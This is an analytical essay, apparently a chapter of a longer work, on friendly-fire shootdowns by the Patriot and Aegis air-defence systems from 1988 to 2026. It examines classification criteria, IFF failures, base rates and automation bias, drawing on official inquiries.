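The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to defend against aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of working with the system as an Army psychologist. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic for the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, which the United States had deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

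Patriot works at lower altitudes, where a computer can confuse missiles with aircraft, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley says the Army came out of that war with too much confidence in the automatic mode. He isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned against relying on it in an unpublished 1992 paper, but he gave that warning long before the 2003 shootdowns.

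In 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.

### The Tornado's descent

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot interceptor hit the British Tornado ZG710 as it returned to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was about 5.5 kilometers up. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry.

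The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward them. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

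The criteria aren't public, but invented numbers show why their breadth matters. Suppose the world's anti-radiation missiles fly at 200 to 1,200 meters per second and one enemy's fly at 600 to 900. A jet descending at 220 meters per second is within the worldwide range but far outside the enemy's. With the narrower range, the system wouldn't classify the jet as a missile, but it might also miss a missile that the enemy had bought in secret.

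The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A jet flying at 200 meters per second in a 30-degree bank changes its heading by 16 degrees in ten seconds. If it was pointing at the battery before the turn and is 12 kilometers away afterward, its new course will miss the battery by about 3 kilometers. A missile homing on the radar would keep turning back toward it. A longer track would therefore have helped distinguish the jet from a missile, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

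In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) puts the time for the engagement decision at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable because investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, although Hawley may have been measuring a different interval. If the crew did have so little time, expecting them to wait would be less reasonable.

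The computer classified the Tornado as a missile, but people decided to fire. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre confirms that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's identification. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a cause, but there the word means working apart from headquarters rather than firing by itself. Requiring a person to approve each target didn't prevent the mistake because that person relied on the computer's wrong classification.

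### The other causes of the Tornado's loss

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Two were the classification criteria and the crew's doctrine and training, which had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The other six were:

- **Rules of engagement.** They weren't strong enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile.
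- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- **IFF procedures.** The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it didn't have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.
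- **The Tornado's transponder.** It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
- **Routes.** The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but these procedures didn't take account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- **Instructions.** The guidance for crews flying without working IFF was misleading.

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The crew didn't know their transponder had failed, so the procedures for returning with a failed one didn't help them.

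The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, and that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. Missing codes do raise the risk in general, but if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would have made no difference that night.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the crew followed the rules and weren't negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This account is compatible with the British findings but leaves out most of them. A broken transponder explains why nothing corrected the mistake, but not why a descending jet resembled a missile.

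Most of the factors on the British list weren't broken parts. McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis on the shootdown, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that accidents in complex systems can happen without any component failing, because the components interact unsafely. One component probably did fail in this case, but the criteria, the routes and the crew's training all worked as their planners intended.

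### A missile that did not exist

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that each target would be checked again before a battery could fire. Around the same time, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Pilots knew about the danger. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18C from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On April 2, two Patriot interceptors destroyed his jet near Karbala as he was returning from a mission, killing him.

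The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were targets. Each report made the operators more confident that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

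Their confidence would have been reasonable if the two reports had been independent. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 cases, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object only once in a million cases. But if the same interference affects both radars, the second report adds very little evidence.

Accounts differ on who fired. The Post says the command center ordered the launch of two interceptors. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage from the summary that says only that the center ordered the battery to "launch status" and that the launch followed. The passage also says the center violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status, but doesn't explain how.

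Hawley explains that in the F/A-18 case, the officer directing the engagement told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready because he wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He removed the last barrier to automatic fire without meaning to order a shot, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire.

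An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The Navy told White's father that White saw the launch and tried to evade the interceptors, but that they hit him in less than ten seconds. That would have left the officer very little time to realize that the missile on the screen didn't exist and abort the interceptors.

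### How the false track arose

Central Command's summary doesn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a missile. According to Hawley, investigators later attributed the missile track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, adds that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks, or "ghost tracks".

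If a radar mistakes another radar's pulse for its own echo, it calculates the wrong range. A timing error of ten microseconds changes the calculated range by 1.5 kilometers, and a series of such errors can look like movement. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suggested that the computers then matched the false targets to real aircraft nearby. He was not part of the investigation, so the details remain uncertain.

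The interceptors that hit White's jet were PAC-3s, which use their own radar on the final approach and destroy a target by colliding with it. Hawley believes that the interceptors searched for the supposed missile, found nothing there and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. Postol's observation that they made large course corrections supports this. Central Command says instead that operators misidentified the jet itself. Both accounts could be partly right if the radars were tracking the F/A-18 when interference made them show a false path for it.

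Patriot had falsely detected missiles before 2003. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a history of missile alerts in the 1991 war, counts 20 false detections and cites reports that batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at them. It found no such launches after January 23, 1991, presumably because of changes to the equipment and software. Conditions were different in 2003. John Pike, a defense analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to have so many batteries close together.

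A true ballistic trajectory is hard to confuse with an aircraft's flight, and nothing suggests that White was flying one. The computer's criteria for a ballistic missile may have been good, but it applied them to a track that didn't represent his motion.

### Crews trained to trust the computer

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked researchers how to keep Patriot operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about the operators' absolute trust in automation. Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading investigation documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train and operate.

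According to Hawley, operational tests well before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers didn't fully fix this in the software, and operators' training didn't cover it, so crews could go on believing that the computer wouldn't misclassify an aircraft as an anti-radiation or ballistic missile. The developers had assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could.

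Their training made this less likely. Army investigators criticized it for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, meaning relying on a computer more than its performance justifies. Crews that had practiced only the correct response to a missile symbol were poorly prepared to ask whether the symbol was wrong.

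Hawley's explanation is a reconstruction without experimental tests, so it can't establish how much any one cause contributed. But the British inquiry independently identified training as a factor. The Defense Science Board, whose members also heard briefings from the contractors, similarly found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit the war in Iraq well.

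The Defense Science Board identified two other shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The larger air defense network also shared much less information than people assumed. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes had no reliable way to combine their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

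A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the design could still have been wrong for the conditions. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, thought operators could have taken a larger part in the decision without slowing it much.

*Machine Failing*, by contrast, argues that even an experienced crew would have had little time or information to overrule the computer, and that the Army should have involved operators while developers could still change the design. The point about time and information fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had a minute. In the F/A-18 case, every report available to the command center described the same missile.

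*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which had a comparable degree of automation, and concludes that training and doctrine can lead organizations to use the same technology in very different ways. On the ship that Scharre described, the captain chose the rules for automatic fire and the crew tested them against ordinary traffic. A Patriot crew in 2003 was given a worldwide description of anti-radiation missiles and told to trust it.

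### Why a rare error produced many mistaken shots

When harmless objects greatly outnumber missiles (a low base rate of missiles), a classifier can be right about nearly every aircraft and still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a computer recognizes every missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. In a month with 50,000 friendly flights and ten missiles, it reports 50 false missiles and ten real ones. It classifies 99.9 percent of the flights correctly, but five out of six missile symbols the operator sees are false.

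Share of missile reports that are false = false reports / (false reports + true reports)

The following cases use invented numbers throughout.

| Situation | Friendly flights | Missiles | Flights mistaken for missiles | False reports | True reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy sky, few missiles | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Same sky, better computer | 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
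| Heavy attack, few flights | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

As with the invented Aegis rule, the share of false reports depends on the traffic as well as the computer. An operator can reasonably trust nearly every report in the heavy attack, but in the busy sky a third of the reports are false even after a tenfold improvement.

IFF can eliminate most false reports if nearly all friendly aircraft answer its queries. If 49 in 50 answer, only one of the 50 false reports in the busy sky remains, and the share of reports that are false falls from 83 to 9 percent. If only half answer, 25 remain and the share is still 71 percent. These figures assume that friendly aircraft that fly like missiles are no more likely than others to have a broken transponder.

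In 2003, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by about as much as in the invented busy sky. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, which it described as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries had observed every flight once, they would have made almost 2.5 million observations. The real number is unknown, but the Board's task force put the possible observations in the millions and warned that, with so many, even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown.

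Patriot destroyed about one coalition flight in 20,500. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18 percent were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident. Patriot didn't fire in that incident, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of mistaken shots.

Neither percentage is the rate at which the computer mistook jets for missiles. That rate must have been higher than the number of shootdowns suggests, because some errors ended without a launch. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. But a radar could lock on to a jet without the computer mistaking it for a missile, so the rate can't be calculated from the pilots' reports.

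### The missiles that Patriot did stop

The Defense Science Board reports that Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. No ballistic missile killed any coalition troops or did any damage, and the board's task force called the missile defense a "substantial success".

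Batteries also correctly ignored some missiles. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that the batteries didn't fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Iron Dome also uses ballistic trajectories this way to decide whether to fire.

*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports a more skeptical view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank. She pointed out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot couldn't deal with low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and didn't break up in flight as Scuds had. But it said they were still somewhat demanding targets, because they had a short range and needed to be intercepted high up in case they carried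 chemical weapons.

This record is good evidence that Patriot could recognize a ballistic missile, but much weaker evidence about what else its computer would classify as one. The 41,000 friendly flights were the test of that, and they included a jet descending toward its base at a speed and angle within the broad criteria for a missile.

How reliably motion identifies a missile depends on what else is in the air. Safeguard's designers could expect few aircraft at the edge of space, and a crew facing a mass attack might accept broad criteria because most of the objects would be missiles. Such broad criteria were much riskier beside an airbase where jets returned every night. Friendly jets also return to aircraft carriers, and in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook a friendly jet for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril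 of AI*.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest changes took decisions away from the batteries. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. According to Hawley, after White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, prohibited them from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense.

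Hawley thinks this rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get authorization. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the delay harmed no one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The decision is important evidence about why armed forces accept automatic fire. Commanders withdrew their permission once they stopped trusting the system to recognize an incoming missile, although crews had no more time to respond to one in April than in March. Short warning time alone can't explain that change. The restriction was also easier to accept in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights than it would have been under heavy attack.

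Britain concentrated on IFF. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was implementing these recommendations. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors to protect returning jets even if their transponders were broken.

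The US Army changed Patriot's software. It also began developing a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis ship, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to control the shooting. It added situations like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system isn't always right.

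Accounts differ on how well the changes worked. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns. But when Hawley and his colleagues took part in a test of the new software around 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. The crews' training hadn't gone as planned, so it is hard to separate the software's faults from the operators'. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced unfamiliar situations.

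## Iran Air 655, USS Gettysburg and Kuwait: shootings decided by people

After the losses of 2003, commanders stopped Patriot batteries from firing without higher approval. This remedy works only if people judge an aircraft's identity and intent better than a computer judges its motion. Two shootdowns help test whether they do. The American cruisers USS Vincennes, in 1988, and USS Gettysburg, in 2024, both had the Aegis combat system, and each shot down a harmless aircraft after its captain, not an automatic rule, decided to fire.

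### The airliner that was climbing

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The flight, an Airbus A300 making its regular trip to Dubai, left 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard.

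Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's data tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed, height and IFF replies second by second, so his team could compare what Aegis had measured with the crew's belief that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

| Distance from the Vincennes | Recorded height | Recorded speed | What crew members recalled |
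|---|---|---|---|
| 37 km | 3,050 m | 185 m/s | Two operators: it was descending |
| 28 km | 3,350 m | about 190 m/s | An air controller: 2,350 m |
| 22 km | 3,770 m | 196 m/s | An operator heard that it had dropped 1,500 to 1,800 m |
| 18.5 km (first missile launched) | 3,950 m | 198 m/s | An operator: 2,380 m |
| 15 km (missile hit) | 4,110 m | 197 m/s | An operator: about 2,100 m |

The airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until the missile hit it. Throughout the flight, its transponder sent the same code in Mode 3, the IFF mode that military and civilian aircraft share. Witnesses aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometers from the Vincennes, confirmed the climb and the code. But the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 2,380 meters at 229 meters per second. In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,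 also said the plane was flying too fast, diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Some of the recollections probably mixed up events before and after the missile hit. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet (2,380 meters) at a range of six nautical miles. Fogarty found this height on the tapes, but it was recorded 33 seconds after the hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

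### How the crew came to see an F-14

As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing rule, not because of anything it had done. Shortly afterward, the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode 2, which is for military aircraft only, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

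The Mode 2 reply probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track and sent queries through a separate control unit, which accepted replies only from a set distance. That distance didn't update as the airliner moved, and he left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. Aegis, which matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner.

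The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. The Stark had been attacked only the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and commanders had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Only two of those challenges were to airliners, and 125 were to Iranian military aircraft.

The last figure could easily mislead a crew because it describes only the aircraft that crews had chosen to challenge. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. An aircraft taking off from there was much more likely to be an airliner than the record of challenges suggested.

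Someone checked the airline timetable but missed Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. Another officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment, but the identification didn't change.

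The Vincennes crew also took the airliner's silence as evidence against it. They repeatedly warned it on military and civilian distress frequencies, but they addressed some of the warnings to an "Iranian F-14", and none made clear to an airline pilot which aircraft they meant. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening to the civilian distress frequency.

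### The reported dive

In the last minute before the launch, a petty officer repeatedly reported over the ship's internal network that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer was convinced he was watching an attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

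Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer confused range with height or that others heard his ranges as heights. This fits well with the reported descent, which General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote was 1,000 feet per mile. If someone reads out the range in miles as "eleven, ten, nine" and a listener takes the numbers for thousands of feet, the aircraft will seem to lose 1,000 feet with each mile. Both explanations may be partly right, since a listener who expected a dive would be less likely to question the numbers.

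Crist wrote that the officer advising Rogers on air defense would have seen that the aircraft was climbing if he had glanced at his own console. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data. The large screens that Rogers relied on couldn't show height in real time, and Rogers was also directing the gunfight while one of the ship's two main guns was jammed.

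Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an aircraft at 4,000 meters could still attack and the other warning signs remained. The aircraft had left a military airfield, it was getting closer, it didn't answer, and it gave off no radar signals that would identify it. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Rogers might still have fired, because the correct data showed that the aircraft was climbing but not that it was an airliner.

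Speed couldn't have shown whether the aircraft was an airliner or an F-14. An Airbus normally climbed at 180 to 190 meters per second, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 180 to 206. Crowe pointed out that the makers of Aegis had never advertised that it could identify an aircraft's type, and its radar operators couldn't judge a contact's size.

The aircraft's path was more informative than anyone on the ship seems to have noticed. Rogers believed it was staying at a constant bearing, the sign of a collision course. The bearing did change by only about one degree between 87 and 52 kilometers, but it had shifted seven degrees from its first value by 30 kilometers and 15 degrees by 18.5 kilometers. With these bearings and the aircraft's heading of about 210 degrees, the miss-distance formula gives a closest approach of roughly 7 kilometers, ignoring the ship's own movement. An F-14 would have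 had to come within about 4 kilometers to use an unguided bomb, but it could have fired a guided missile from farther away, so a path that misses the ship doesn't prove that an aircraft is harmless.

Rogers showed some restraint: his adviser wanted to fire at 37 kilometers, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode, but someone had set it to hold fire. Fogarty concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told in the three minutes and 40 seconds he had. The military was investigating its own forces, and Iran didn't provide the flight recorder, but the tapes are hard to doubt because the Navy had no reason to want them to contradict its crew.

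### Gettysburg: friendly jets on the way home

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. The ships and aircraft had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. As the last jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's crew mistook F/A-18s for more cruise missiles.

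The cruiser fired one missile at each of two jets. The first jet's two crew members ejected seconds before the missile hit. The second jet's crew accelerated and nearly ejected, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Marine Corps Times reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members didn't speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. Passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and elsewhere also describe equipment that had been failing for weeks:

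- **IFF.** The system intermittently showed old information, failed to display encrypted Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks. The crew on duty didn't know that it wasn't working.
- **Data link.** Link 16, the network on which friendly aircraft automatically report their positions, had failed many times. On the day of the attack it was down for about three hours, though it came back more than two hours before the shooting.
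- **Ship's radar.** The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- **Airborne radar.** The E-2D radar plane overhead, which might have filled the gap, had a radar problem of its own.

These faults removed the evidence that the F/A-18s were friendly, but didn't make them look hostile. The crew labeled the jets "unknown" because they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Marine Corps Times. A missing IFF reply makes an aircraft look much more suspicious to a crew that trusts its IFF than to a crew that knows the system is broken.

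A change of watch made this worse. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators hadn't heard about the IFF fault, although "multiple data points" should still have shown them that the aircraft were friendly. The crew also knew little about the carrier's plans. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that night's strike, and members of its watch didn't understand when or how the jets would return.

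Others in the strike group knew the shooting was a mistake. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the group didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### Whether the jets flew like missiles

The Navy's summary and the news accounts of the investigation don't give the jets' speed, height or heading. The best available figures come from the pilot of the jet that was hit, whose account spread on social media and later appeared in the investigation. Liberty Nation quotes him as saying he was flying at 17,000 feet (5,200 meters) and about 300 knots, descending toward the carrier.

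Three hundred knots is 154 meters per second. Pilots usually quote the speed on their instruments, which reads low in thin air, so the true speed may have been nearer 200 meters per second. A typical subsonic anti-ship missile is much faster, at 290 meters per second. The difference in height is much clearer, because such a missile usually makes its final approach a few meters above the sea. Unless the jet had descended a long way by the time the cruiser fired, it was flying far too high to look like one.

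The aircraft's direction was more suspicious. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) examined another pilot's account before the Navy had confirmed it. That account describes three aircraft following one another toward the carrier, five miles apart. They were about 20 miles out when the cruiser fired. On a radar screen, this could resemble a string of missiles aimed at the carrier, though no published account shows that the crew reasoned this way.

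Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, suggests in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* how the ship lost the jet's identification. By his account, an operator had received a valid encrypted reply from the jet, but the ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. If so, the crew lost a correct identification when they lost the old track, and the jet's motion on the new track should have made them doubt the label. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. The investigation confirms the radar gap and the IFF faults, but its published passages don't confirm his sequence of events.

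Eyer also explains that ships under attack must destroy anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, a missing reply can be enough to make a friendly jet a target, no matter how it is moving.

Lack of time doesn't explain the mistake well. If the jet was 20 nautical miles from the carrier, it was at least three minutes away at either speed. Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

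The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond the captain's control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation. But they judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship the following month. Marine Corps Times says he was relieved of his post. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him for cause.

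This verdict was much harsher than the one on Rogers, though both ships had evidence on board that contradicted the captain's belief. The circumstances may explain the difference. Rogers was in a gunfight and the aircraft came from an enemy airfield, while Hodges fired at jets lining up to land on his own group's carrier.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait on the night of March 1–2, 2026. Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, but unnamed people cited in press reports blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If the pilot fired, a person chose the targets, as on the two cruisers, but a ground battery could have been in automatic mode. Until investigators establish which account is right, the losses are weak evidence about either human judgment or recognition by motion.

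An American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Central Command attributed this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down F-16*, describe this as a preliminary assessment. The assessment doesn't explain why the other aircraft targeted the F-16.

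### Whether a computer would have held its fire

In the Vincennes case, the motion data were right, but people misreported or ignored them. The data left the aircraft's type unclear but showed that it was not diving. In the Gettysburg case, the pilot's figures suggest that the motion was also a poor match for a missile. The 2003 Patriot losses were different because the computer itself had wrongly reported a missile.

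The invented Aegis rule for low-flying missiles, applied to both aircraft, shows which evidence would have protected them.

| Condition for automatic fire | Iran Air 655 at launch | First F/A-18, by its pilot's account |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 km from the ship | Met | Unknown |
| Speed of 200 to 1,000 m/s | Not met, but only just | Not met or borderline |
| Less than 100 m above the sea | Not met | Not met |
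| Will pass within 1 km of the ship | Not met | Unknown |
| No valid encrypted IFF reply | Met | Probably met, because of the faults |
| Not identified as friendly or neutral | Met ("F-14") | Met ("unknown") |
| Result | Don't fire | Don't fire |

The rule would have spared both aircraft only because of their motion. The conditions about identity, which are supposed to protect harmless aircraft, would not have protected either of them. This supports the view that people under stress make errors that a computer checking measurements would not, such as hearing a range as a height or letting a warning about the July 4 weekend affect how they read an altitude.

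But Aegis would have held fire under this rule because the rule is narrow, not because a computer applies it. It would also have held fire on a real F-14 attacking from 4,000 meters, the threat Rogers thought he faced. To cover that threat, he would have needed to drop the height condition, lower the minimum speed and allow for a path several kilometers to one side. The airliner would then have met every condition, and Aegis would have fired at it even if no one had misjudged its height. The case for recognition by motion is stronger for the Gettysburg, whose crew thought they were shooting at cruise missiles, which the narrow rule describes.

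Better equipment and teamwork might also have prevented both shootings. Two crew members on the Sides concluded from similar data that Flight 655 was a civilian flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. Their task was easier because they weren't exchanging fire with gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading for them. On the Gettysburg, a working IFF system would probably have identified the jets before anyone had to interpret their motion. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, after finding that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It also started 15 training initiatives.

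Neither shootdown can show whether people or computers make more mistakes, because no one investigates the many times a crew correctly held its fire. Crews in the Gulf challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times in the month before Flight 655, apparently without shooting any down. Nobody knows how many of those aircraft a computer following a broad automatic rule would have fired at.

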